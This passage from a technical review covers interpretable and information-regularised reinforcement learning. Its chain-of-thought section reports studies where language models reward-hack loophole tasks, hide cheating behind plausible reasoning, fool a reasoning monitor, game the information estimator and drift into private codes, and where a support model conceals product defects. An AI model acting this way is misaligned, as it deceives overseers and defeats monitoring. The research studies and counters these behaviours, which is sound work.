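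A short tree of pixel values would still be hard to read, so another network first separates each frame into objects and describes each object with a few features. In *Flappy Bird*, where a bird has to fly between pillars, one feature tracks the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. The tree's top levels sensibly give moving down a larger advantage when the bird is close to the upper pillar.

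| Tree for *Flappy Bird* | Leaves | Variance reduction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tree on pixels | 1,007 | 0.0851 |
| Most accurate tree on pixels | 1,144 | 0.0959 |
| Standard tree on object features | 204 | 0.0823 |
| RAMi | 62 | 0.0853 |

Much of the reduction in tree size came from the object features, and the search shrank the tree further. The most accurate pixel tree fitted the network about 12% better than RAMi but had 18 times as many leaves. In two Atari games, RAMi's trees had 76 and 83 leaves and fitted better than all the alternatives.

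Liu, Sun and colleagues showed the features to 12 reinforcement learning practitioners, varying one feature at a time to show how the picture changed. All 12 correctly identified what the features represented, and 10 preferred RAMi's tree to explanations based on pixels. However, the researchers warn that the features are not guaranteed to be clear in every game.

### Small but unreadable representations

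A bottleneck limits how much information gets through, but the reader also has to understand the form that information takes. InfoBot's z is a list of unlabelled numbers, and compressing it further doesn't label them. The penalty also doesn't favour a readable list of facts over a scrambled version of it, because both carry the same information.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, make this objection about networks that classify text. They respond by letting only complete sentences of the input through the bottleneck. One network gives each sentence a probability of selection, and a second network classifies the text using only the selected sentences. The penalty keeps the selection probabilities close to a target, such as 10%. The target is needed because always selecting every sentence would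 let the whole text through, even though the selection itself would carry no information.

| Task and model | Task score | Overlap with passages people marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, full text | 89.5 | 33.7 |
| Fact-checking, selected sentences | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| Fact-checking, selection trained partly on human marks | 88.8 | 63.9 |
| Film reviews, full text | 91.0 | 35.1 |
| Film reviews, selected sentences | 84.0 | 27.5 |
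| Film reviews, selection trained partly on human marks | 85.4 | 28.2 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100. The selected sentences are readable, but they often differ from the passages that people consider important. Having people mark the important passages in a quarter of the training examples helped a lot in fact-checking but very little with film reviews. The sentence shown to the reader may also fail to explain the answer. If the first network kept an early sentence for true claims and a late one for false claims, the second could answer from the position alone, regardless of the sentence's content.

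For an agent, the equivalent would be a policy that receives only a few named variables at each step, such as the position of the ball. Limiting the number of inputs isn't enough if the inputs are unreadable. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a robot's policy receives a small, fixed number of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the image and are influenced by the instruction. This raised average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, from 83.2% to 97.0%, while a noisy bottleneck of InfoBot's kind lowered it. When the researchers changed the instruction but not the image, the limited set of tokens changed by 49.7%, compared with 5.4% for the full set. The small set is therefore much more specific to the task, but an engineer would still need probes to find out what its tokens represent.

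## Tying a language model's written reasoning to its output

A language model that reasons before answering produces an intermediate representation, its chain of thought, in words that anyone can read without the probes needed for visual tokens. Ordinary training rewards this text only for leading to a good output, so it can omit what a reader most needs to know or describe a different plan from the one the output follows.

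To tie a language model's chain of thought Z to its output O, Anwar and colleagues add the mutual information between them given the prompt X, I(O;Z∣X), to the reward.

### Scoring an output under other samples' reasoning

Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples 16 responses to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the others. The same 16 samples supply the information estimate. For response i it is

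Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ∣zᵢ,x) − log [(1/16) Σ π(oᵢ∣zₖ,x)]

The first term uses the probability of the output given the chain of thought that preceded it. The second uses the output's average probability across all 16 chains of thought, including that one. The model can compute these probabilities itself, so the method needs no posterior network.

With a group of four instead of 16, for example, an output might have a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the other three pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.3, so the score is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 nats. If the probability were 0.8 in all four cases, the score would be zero, because the output would be no more likely given its own reasoning than given any other. Like other contrastive estimates, the score has a ceiling, which is ln 16 = 2.77 nats for a group of 16.

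Anwar and colleagues then divide the score by the number of tokens in the output, so that longer outputs don't get a higher reward, multiply it by a constant and cap the result. In their coding task the constant is 20 and the cap is 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. If the output in the example were 20 tokens long, it would score 0.049 nats per token and receive the full 0.5.

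The score can be high only if the outputs differ. If all 16 responses give the same correct answer, every chain of thought predicts it and the score is close to zero. If eight responses give 12 and eight give 15, and each answer follows clearly from its own reasoning, they all score 0.69 nats. On questions with one short answer, the information term therefore favours a model that gives inconsistent answers, and the task reward has to counteract this.

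### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

Monitoring requires a model's reasoning and output to share information, but this is not enough, because the monitor can use only the information about the attribute Y it looks for, such as cheating on tests. Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this information can help. A monitor that reads the prompt X and the reasoning Z is at most √(2 × I(Y;Z∣X)) more accurate than an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, with the information in nats. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about cheating beyond what the prompt provides, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

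They also calculate the minimum information a given accuracy requires. If the prompt leaves cheating and honesty equally likely, this minimum is the same as for the left-right policy. For example, being right 90% of the time requires at least 0.53 bits.

A real monitor falls short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues treat it as if it first predicted the output from the reasoning and then judged the predicted output, and they bound its total error by the sum of the errors in these two steps:

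- The *information gap* is the divergence between the outputs that really follow from the reasoning and those the monitor expects. It is large if the monitor can't follow the model's abbreviations, for instance.
- The *elicitation error* is the divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement of it. A monitor may foresee exactly what a program will do and still not recognise it as cheating.

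Training the monitor on the model's reasoning and outputs can reduce the information gap. Reducing the elicitation error requires a more capable monitor or clearer instructions. If the model serves as its own monitor, the information gap disappears, because the model has the right probabilities for its own outputs, but the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two in current models, which are not good at reasoning in hidden codes.

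### Results on three tasks with loopholes

The researchers built three tasks in which a model can earn the task reward by cheating. In the coding task, the model sees two tests and can write a program that handles only those two cases, and a third, hidden test detects this. In the mathematics task, the checker accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earns the reward if the translation compiles, even if it is trivial and unrelated to the original.

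A second language model, the monitor, reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the output, and judges whether the model is cheating. In some runs the model also earned reward for the monitor's approval. The table gives end-of-training results for models with 7 billion parameters. The fourth row is a reference method that rewards the model when the monitor's verdict is correct, so it needs the true labels.

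| Reward | Coding: cheats | Coding: monitor correct | Maths: cheats | Maths: monitor correct | Lean: cheats | Lean: monitor correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 96% | 92% | 99% | 32% | 85% | 16% |
| Task and approval | 72% | 28% | 97% | 6% | 98% | 1% |
| Task, approval and information | 12% | 89% | 1% | 94% | 26% | 51% |
| Task, approval and correct verdicts | 5% | 94% | 1% | 94% | 6% | 81% |
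| Task with the loophole closed | 7% | 92% | 3% | 90% | 7% | 79% |

With only the task reward, the coding model cheated openly and the monitor detected it. In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning began to look like genuine work while the output used the loophole, although the reward did not favour misleading the monitor. Rewarding approval made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks.

The information term greatly reduced cheating without any labels, probably because it stops the model from pairing honest-looking reasoning with a cheating output. If the output has to follow from the reasoning, the model must either reveal the cheating and lose the monitor's approval or solve the problem properly. The model produced correct outputs 71% of the time in coding, 19% in mathematics and 23% in Lean, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% when the loophole was closed. The result also held for Gemma-4-12B,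 a model from another family, which cheated in Lean 18% of the time with approval and information, compared with 83% with the task reward alone.

The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how often the model cheats. A monitor that called every response honest would be right about 88% of the time in the coding run with the information term and 99% in the mathematics run. The monitor's accuracies of 89% and 94% therefore don't show that it could catch the remaining cheating. The information estimate didn't always track accuracy either. While the model trained for approval without the information term, the two fell together in coding and mathematics (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87) but were almost unrelated in Lean (−0.1).

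Anwar and colleagues also had a language model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning how well an unaided person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning how completely it contains the steps that lead to the output. Legibility was above 3.9 in every run, including those in which the model cheated almost all the time. Coverage varied much more:

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
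|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, approval and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the mathematics column, the model trained for approval cheated 97% of the time and the one with the information term 1% of the time, yet their reasoning got almost the same coverage score. The score is limited because a judge can find a chain of thought complete and easy to understand even when the output doesn't follow from it.

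Coverage in coding may be low partly because the model has little need for its reasoning there. Before this training, it solved 69.4% of the coding problems with a chain of thought and 68.4% without one. In mathematics, the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct was 34% with reasoning and 16% without.

### Copying the output into the reasoning

A model can make its output easy to predict by copying it into the chain of thought. Such a copy gives no new information to a monitor that can already see the output. In Lean, 53% of the chains of thought from the model with the information term contained the whole output word for word, compared with none from the model trained with this loophole closed.

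Many of these copies seem to be drafts. They typically began a little over halfway through the reasoning, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of responses, compared with 0.5% when the loophole was closed. Deleting all the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of the three tasks, so copying does not explain the improvement.

One stress test involved training a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some prompts told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and others explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

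| Reward | Prompt | Correct answers | Information estimate | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Standard | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% |
| Information | Mentions the reward | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% |
| Information | Explains the estimator | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% |
| Task | Standard | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% |
| Task | Explains the estimator | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% |

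With the standard prompt, accuracy was about ten points lower under the information reward than under the task reward. Adding an information term to the task reward would not necessarily cause the same drop. Anwar and colleagues label each of these runs with a single reward, but label combined rewards in the other tasks as sums. If the labels are complete, the model trained on the information reward received no reward for correct answers. The gap also nearly vanished when the prompt mentioned the reward or explained the estimator.

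A separate judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in at most about 1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that these did not meaningfully affect the estimate. However, the prompt that mentioned the reward raised the estimate by 26%, a slightly larger absolute increase than switching from the task reward to the information reward produced. It also made repeated answers common and lowered coverage from 3.81 to 3.52. This suggests copying could become a problem in models that have information about how their trainers score them.

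### Private codes

The information term uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a code that only the model understands can receive the maximum score. To test whether this happens, the researchers rewarded models for solving simple equations and for reasoning that made the monitor predict a wrong answer.

Without the information term, a 3-billion-parameter model left out steps. The monitor rejected nearly all its reasoning, and the model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it sometimes made mistakes in the steps it hadn't written down. Five runs with the term had three outcomes. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, its reasoning included errors that didn't carry over into its answers, which is a weak form of private code. In the last, which had by far the highest information estimate, the reasoning became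 unintelligible to the monitor and the model failed at the equations.

In the last run, the monitor had instructions to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps no longer worked. The same instructions had the opposite effect on a 7-billion-parameter model with the information term, whose reasoning became almost fully readable to the monitor. Without them, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of that model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the information with another model's probabilities, which would be low for a code it can't decode, but they have not tested this.

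### Restoring readable reasoning after training

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the information reward in a separate stage, after other training has made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. This stage has no reward for correct answers and no feedback from a monitor. The paper changes the objective in two ways.

First, they concentrate on the least informative reasoning, because the average score can rise when clear reasoning becomes clearer, without any improvement in the cases a monitor is most likely to miss. They cap each score at the 75th percentile of its group, so a response gains nothing by improving beyond that level. When they maximised the average instead, the reasoning scored lower in every comparison, both on average and in the worst of four samples.

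Second, they limit how far the output that follows a given chain of thought can move from what a reference model would produce:

D(π(o∣x,z)‖π_ref(o∣x,z)) ≤ ε

D is the χ² divergence, Σ (p − q)²/q, where p is the new probability of an output and q is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model writes plans 1 and 2 equally often. After plan 1, it writes program A 90% of the time and program B otherwise, and it does the reverse after plan 2. A new model could swap the meanings of the plans without changing how often it produces each program or the mutual information between plan and program. A limit on the overall mix of outputs would not prevent this swap. However, the divergence for each plan would be 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1 ≈ 7.1, which exceeds the budgets ε of 1 or less used in the experiments.

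The limit works much like the frozen guesser that kept a humanoid's codes tied to human movements. It discourages the model from developing a new private code, but it can't remove one that the reference model already has. The model can still change which plans it writes, and therefore what it does overall.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly on GPQA questions. This lowered its monitorability score, the geometric mean of coverage and legibility, from 3.79 to 3.48. The new stage recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It also raised accuracy from 44.3% to 46.6%, still below the original model's 50.4%.

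Longer reasoning has more room for the steps that a judge looks for, so undoing the compression would recover some of the loss. If this explained all of the recovery, the share of the loss recovered and the share of tokens still saved would add up to roughly 100%. They add up to 137% on GPQA and 125% on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the stage recovered 23.6% of the loss and preserved 72.5% of the saving, a total of only 96%. In the comparison with average information, the GPQA model with these settings scores 3.465, below the 3.480 from which it supposedly recovered, so the two sets of absolute scores don't seem to be on the same scale.

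The second experiment started from a coding model that cheated and hid the cheating in its reasoning. "Caught" is the share of cheating programs the monitor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of other programs it flagged.

| Model | Cheats | Correct programs | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
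| Information with the limit (ε = 0.4) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the model cheated least, but more than two-thirds of its programs were simply wrong. With the limit, almost half were correct and about 17% were undetected cheats, down from 85%.

To see what had changed, the researchers exchanged reasoning between the old and new models. When the old model wrote programs from the new model's reasoning, 47.6% were correct, compared with 48.2% when the new model used its own. When the new model worked from the old model's reasoning, only 10.8% were correct. The improvement therefore came from the reasoning, and the two models still wrote programs of similar quality when given the same reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that the method did not depend on a private code that only the new model could read.

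In the third experiment, a customer-support model had learned from documents to deny known product defects and to hide this in its reasoning. After the new stage, it denied 24.5% of defects instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials instead of 39.5%. Without the limit, the denials stopped. Some may have remained with the limit because it kept the output close to what a deceptive reference model would have written after the same reasoning. In the coding experiment, the limit had preserved the ability to write correct programs. Its value therefore depends on which of the reference model's behaviours are worth keeping.

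The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors predicted more accurately from partial reasoning whether a response would be safe. For the weaker monitor, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one benchmark and by three to five points on the others.

There is less evidence that the reasoning came to have more influence on the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. On GPQA, the share of chains of thought containing such a passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9% for the compressed model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

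### Strategy numbers for a language model

The strategy numbers of Shah and colleagues serve a different purpose, to make repeated attempts at a problem less alike. If each attempt succeeds half the time, five independent attempts include a success 97% of the time, while five copies of one attempt do so only 50% of the time. *UpSkill* aims to maximise the information between the strategy number C and the whole response τ, reasoning and answer together:

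I(τ;C∣X) = E[log p(τ∣C,X) − log p(τ∣X)]

DIAYN uses this kind of objective for skills, but this version needs no guesser because the model can calculate a response's probability under each of five numbers.

Shah and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, more information increases the gain from repeated attempts. The strategies must average out to the original model, and a strategy that changes the distribution of responses must also change the chance of success, roughly in proportion. The second assumption fails if a strategy changes only the language or layout of the response, as several of the learned strategies mostly did.

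The information reward can help even without correct answers to learn from. On school mathematics problems, it raised the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct from 86.0% to 91.2% for a Qwen model and from 90.4% to 91.2% for a Llama model, though both results come from versions saved before training collapsed. For a smaller model, the chance fell from 70.4% to 62.0%. The benefits of combining the information and task rewards didn't carry over reliably from mathematics to programming. The Llama model solved 50.6% of programming problems in a single attempt, down from 57.3% before any of this training.

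Whether people can name the strategies depends on the task. In the small arithmetic task, one number led the model to try only division and remainders with large numbers, which is an easily described method. In the word problems, the reward did not favour differences in method over the changes of presentation described earlier, because changing the wording also changes token probabilities.

To reward differences in meaning, Shah and colleagues also tried measuring the information shared by the strategy number and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a response says. This occasionally helped the smaller model, but it often made some of the Qwen model's strategies incoherent or repetitive. They attribute these problems to the difficulty of estimating the information in many dimensions from only 30 responses per question.

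## Setting the weight of information against return

An information term needs a weight, λ, and the right value depends on how much return the agent must give up to make its behaviour clearer. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes, one with a return of 10 and the other with a return of 9. Before each episode it receives one of two equally likely codes, and the designer wants the route to reveal the code.

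| What the agent does | Average return | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better route under both codes | 10 | 0 |
| Takes the better route under one code and picks at random under the other | 9.75 | 0.216 |
| Takes a different route under each code | 9.5 | 0.693 |

Separating the codes completely lowers the return by 0.5 and adds 0.693 nats of information, so it beats ignoring the code once λ exceeds 0.5/0.693, or about 0.72 per nat. The half-way policy in the middle row is never best, because it beats ignoring the code only if λ is above 1.16 and beats complete separation only if λ is below 0.52. As λ rises, the best policy therefore switches directly from the top row to the bottom one.

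If both routes had a return of 10, separation would not reduce return, and any positive λ would favour it. This was the case in InfoRL's test tasks, because Hayat and colleagues had rewritten the rewards so that every variant had the same return.

### Why the best policy jumps

A designer could train the policies in the top and bottom rows and toss a coin before each episode to choose between them. An observer who sees the coin gets no information about the code in half of the episodes and 0.693 nats in the other half, an average of 0.347. An observer who doesn't see the coin is watching the half-way policy and gets only 0.216 nats. The average return is 9.75 in both cases.

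Hiding the coin can never help an observer, so the same inequality holds for any two policies π₁ and π₂, provided the code frequencies are fixed:

I(mixture) ≤ t × I(π₁) + (1 − t) × I(π₂)

Here t is the probability that the coin selects π₁. Information is convex, meaning that the mixture's information is at most the weighted average of the two policies' information. The mixture's return is exactly the weighted average of their returns, so return plus λ times information can't be higher for the mixture than for whichever of the two policies has the higher sum. Maximising the sum therefore favours the individual policies over mixtures of them.

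Penalising information reverses the inequality, so a mixture of policies scores at least as well as the average of its parts. Intermediate policies are often best, and the trade-off is gradual, as in MI-SARSA's curves of return against policy complexity. Weighting information against return then leads to the same kind of policy as requiring a minimum return. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows this for language models, where minimising KL divergence from a reference model while meeting a quality target gives a policy of the same form as optimising the usual weighted sum of reward and divergence.

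Rewarding variety alone also gives a gradual trade-off if the measure of variety is concave, the opposite of convex. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a Gini measure of how evenly an agent visits its goals partly for this reason. If variety in the two-route example is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the routes, the best policy takes the worse route 25% of the time at a weight of 1 and 37.5% of the time at a weight of 2. But this measure does not reward what the operator wanted, a code that determines the route. An agent that picks its route at random scores just as well.

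Because information is convex, the result of training also depends on the starting policy. Suppose λ is 1, which is enough to make separation the best policy, and the agent always takes the better route under the first code. If it takes the worse route less than 42% of the time under the second code, taking it slightly more often loses more return than it gains in information. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps will then push that percentage back to zero. A policy that ignores its code gains from a small change only when λ exceeds 1.44, twice the 0.72 at which separation becomes best. An agent whose codes are already separate can also stay that way after λ falls below 0.72. Training can therefore end in different policies at the same final λ, depending on whether λ was raised or lowered to reach it.

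### Running a sweep

Since the designer rarely knows what the alternatives pay, the practical approach is to train at several weights and compare the results:

1. Train with λ = 0 on several random seeds, leaving the code among the policy's inputs. This gives the return without the term, its variation between runs, and the amount of separation that arises by chance.
2. Choose a central value for λ by dividing the return one would accept losing by the information at stake. With five codes (at most 1.61 nats), someone willing to lose 5 points of return would start near 3.1, or near 0.031 if the algorithm adds up a guess score over 100 steps.
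3. Train on the same number of seeds at weights from about a tenth to ten times that value.
4. Plot return against clarity, with one point for each run.
5. Choose a weight, then train again on new seeds to confirm the result.

Individual points matter because the return jumps at the switching value. Near that value, three runs might end with a return of 10 and two with 9.5. Their average of 9.8 would suggest a mild compromise, but none of the five policies has that return.

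The plot should show clarity on a measure that training did not optimise, such as a new guesser's score or, if people are the intended readers, the accuracy of their predictions.

The average return should be reported with the return of the worst code, because an operator who selects that code gets its return, not the average. In the table above, the average is 9.5, but one code earns 9. The gap was much wider on the running robot of Kumar and colleagues, where the five codes averaged −91 without disturbance but the worst earned −133.

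The final check on new seeds guards against choosing settings because of a lucky run. Kumar and colleagues ran each combination of settings with one seed, chose among them by performance with a single obstacle, and used the chosen settings for all three robots. They reported the main results over three seeds.

The ten-point accuracy gap on GPQA can't replace a sweep over the weight, because it seems to come from testing each reward on its own rather than both together.

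### Signs of a wrong weight

Adding a third code to the example shows what can go wrong at either end of the range. The agent can still take either route, but it can also stand still and earn nothing. If all three codes are equally likely, these are the best policies:

| λ per nat | Behaviour under the three codes | Average return | Worst code | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.52 | Better route, better route, better route | 10 | 10 | 0 |
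| 0.52 to 7.2 | Better route, better route, worse route | 9.67 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Above 7.2 | Better route, worse route, standing still | 6.33 | 0 | 1.10 |

When λ is too low, the agent ignores its codes. Returns are high and nearly equal across codes, and a new guesser does no better than chance. Raising λ may fix this, but the same symptoms can have other causes. Training may be stuck near a policy that ignores the code, in which case starting with a larger λ and lowering it later can help. The agent may also never have discovered another good way to do the task.

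When the information weight is high, the policy stops pursuing the task under one of the codes. Standing still is easy to recognise, so the information term rewards it as much as a useful route. The information estimate is close to its maximum of ln 3, while the worst code's return falls to zero. With many codes, the average return may barely fall. If one code in twenty earns nothing and the rest earn 10, the average is still 9.5.

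A sudden fall in average return between neighbouring weights is a third sign. If clarity rises at the same point, the policy has probably switched to a different solution, and the designer has to decide whether the extra clarity is worth the lost return. If clarity stays flat or falls too, unstable training is the more likely cause. In the three-code example, the best policy is the same for all weights between 0.52 and 7.2, so a finer search in that range would not help.

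### Requiring every code to perform well

A designer may find it easier to say how much return each code must earn than to put a price on a nat. The problem then becomes

maximise information, subject to return(c) ≥ best return − ε for every code c

where ε is the permitted loss. With ε = 1, the three-code agent may use both routes but may not stand still, and nobody has to know that the dangerous weight is 7.2.

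Kumar and colleagues use this formulation in SMERL (2020), their method for coping with damage and obstacles. SMERL adds the information reward only in episodes whose return is within ε of an ordinary SAC agent's.

The switch allows a much larger information weight. Kumar and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, and selected 10 for SMERL and 0.5 for a plain sum of task and information rewards. With five codes, a weight of 10 can raise the reward by as much as 16 at each step. In the environment where they tuned the weight, the task reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, and it starts at only −3. Without the switch, the information reward could easily have overwhelmed the task reward. SMERL was at least as robust as the plain sum in most tests, but it was less robust on a walking robot with failing motors and, to some extent, on the same robot with an obstacle.

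The threshold needs tuning too. Kumar and colleagues tried permitted losses of 10%, 20% and 30% of the SAC return, and 10% gave the most robust policies. The switch also does not guarantee that every code meets the limit, since it only withdraws a bonus from codes that miss it. The running robot's worst code may have missed the limit, because the gap between its best and worst codes was far wider than 10%. The other possibility is that the SAC agent that set the limit performed much worse than the best code.

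Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, replace the switch with a weight that adjusts itself. A code selects one of several policies. The first learns from task reward alone, and its average reward v sets the standard. Every other policy has to earn a share of v, such as 90%, and has its own number w between 0 and 1:

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × diversity reward

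Training raises a policy's w to give the task more weight when its return is below the required share, and lowers w to give diversity more weight when its return is above it. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that this rule assumes v is positive. If the best policy earned −100, 90% of that would be −90, which no policy could reach.

DOMiNO doesn't measure diversity by mutual information. It describes each policy by its average features ψ, in most experiments the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and rewards policy i for moving away from its nearest neighbour j:

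diversity reward = φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s,a) are the features at the current step. If policy i already holds its left foot higher than policy j does, it earns more by raising that foot further. An optional factor, 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, shrinks this reward to zero as the distance ℓ between the two policies reaches a target ℓ₀, and makes it negative beyond that. The designer can therefore ask for a certain amount of difference instead of as much as possible.

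On a simulated two-legged walker rewarded for standing, ten policies with a required share of 90% found visibly different solutions, including standing on both legs, standing on either leg, spreading the legs and stamping. Zahavy and colleagues then compared ways of combining the two rewards, using the same diversity reward for each and five seeds per setting. With a fixed weight, the policies were either diverse with low return or nearly identical with high return, with little in between. With the adjustable weights, return and diversity changed smoothly as the required share changed. SMERL's switch could match the best of these results, but a weight tuned for ten policies produced no diversity with any other number of policies.

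This comparison agrees with the two-route example, although the diversity measure is different. Zahavy and colleagues note that maximising the distance between policies is not a convex problem, whereas minimising it is. They also warn against the "scalarization fallacy", the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by finding the right weight, fixing it and solving the weighted sum. If each code in the two-route example has to earn at least 9.5, the agent can take the worse route at most half the time under either code. The half-way policy is then the best one allowed, though no fixed λ would select it. A weight that rises when the return is below the limit and falls when it is above can keep the agent near that policy.

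The half-way policy is a poor result for an operator, who can't tell which route the second code will produce. A limit of 9 would let each code have its own route. Setting the limit just below the return of the worst acceptable alternative therefore makes more sense than setting it at a round percentage.

Lowering the required share of return doesn't always produce more diverse policies. When the walker had to walk instead of stand, requiring 50% sometimes gave less diversity than requiring a higher share. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that "half walking" may be less stable than walking, which leaves fewer distinct ways to do it.

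### When a limit isn't enough

A constraint protects good alternatives but doesn't help an agent find them. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) tested DOMiNO on a robot arm that had to steer a rod through a maze, push a cube, flip a cube or press a button. The policies mostly earned high returns but differed little. In the button task, all the policies from one training run often pressed with the same part of the arm. A different run might settle on another part, so alternatives existed that the first run had missed.

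Their remedy is to search for varied solutions before training any policy. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts smooth curves that describe the robot's whole sequence of commands, keeping those that perform well and differ from one another. The policies then learn from both these examples and their own experience. Across the four tasks, this gave 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method at similar task performance. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty for collisions in the button task, the policies that had started from examples still pressed the button, but DOMiNO's policies stopped touching it and their returns fell to nearly zero.

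The estimate of the best return also mattered. Braun and colleagues use the highest value that any policy has reached so far, so the estimate can only rise during training. Setting it from the start to the best return from the search made the results worse, because the demand for performance then suppressed diversity too early.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts avoid setting a weight between information and return. They look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game. Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives a new agent no reward for repeating an earlier agent's strategy, defined as the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the earlier position. RAID also excludes strategies with a scoring chance below 10%.

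Twenty ordinary training runs produced only two strategies, a snapshot from the left and a backhand from the right. RAID found both and eight more in ten rounds, which took 14 hours. In its first trial, six of its strategies matched weaknesses that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

The two groups disagree about which settings are easy to understand. Zahavy and colleagues call DOMiNO's required share and target distance interpretable. Fuchs and colleagues reply that a game tester without training in reinforcement learning would find it much harder to express diversity relative to the maximum reward than in metres and shot types. RAID's rule also makes behaviour easier to read, because it expresses each difference in words its users already know. But someone has to choose those words in advance, and the method won't search for a new strategy that differs only in some other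 respect. Training also takes longer as the number of strategies grows, because each one needs its own run.

### Can a readable policy also be the best one?

These methods search for clear behaviour among policies that earn nearly the best return. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that, for one family of problems, a policy can be written in a readable form, as a decision tree, without losing any return.

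Their maze has d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one unit along one axis at a time, every move incurs the same penalty, and the map is known. Every such maze has an optimal decision-tree policy whose depth grows no faster than log k + 2^d. Each question in the tree compares a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates with a fixed number.

In two dimensions, the construction works as follows:

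1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. Find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones.
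4. For each corner of that rectangle, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Go to the corner with the smallest total, and continue from crossing to crossing.

The policy is optimal because the order of moves within an open rectangle doesn't affect the path's length, so the agent can rearrange any shortest path to pass through a corner. As with two routes that have equal return, several policies tie for best, and the designer can pick the one that is simplest to describe without losing any return.

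With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, a reader could trace any single decision through about 20 questions. But the lines can create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for nearly every free rectangle. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, so their theorem guarantees short explanations of individual decisions but doesn't guarantee that anyone could understand the policy as a whole.

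The result also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. A box has four corners in two dimensions but 1,024 in ten, and the tree may have to compare them all. For a humanoid with 69 joint angles, the bound is useful only if most coordinates start at zero, a special case for which the paper gives a better bound. The proof allows for only one kind of noise, a fixed chance that a move fails and leaves the agent where it was. If some ground were slower to cross, the order of moves would matter and the argument would no longer apply.

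The theorem therefore shows that readable policies don't always achieve less return, but it doesn't show how much return they would lose in other tasks. Mansour and colleagues describe that loss as unknown for games such as Go and Atari, where a readable policy that performs well may exist but not have been found. Their method also starts from a complete map and has no information term, so it can't help a designer choose λ for a neural network. One alternative is to train the network for return alone and then distil it into a short program, so that any loss of return occurs in the distillation rather than in training.

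## Testing whether people can read the result

Mansour and colleagues call their maze policies interpretable because they are decision trees. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object that nobody checked whether such trees are easy to read. Policies trained with an information term come with a score, but it only measures how well one particular network can read them.

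That network reads exact joint angles and was trained alongside the policy for thousands of episodes, so the two may rely on a difference that no person would notice, such as a hand raised 10 centimetres instead of 9. To rule this out, a designer needs a reader that was not involved in the training, and the more that reader resembles the intended user, the stronger the evidence.

### Replacing the guesser

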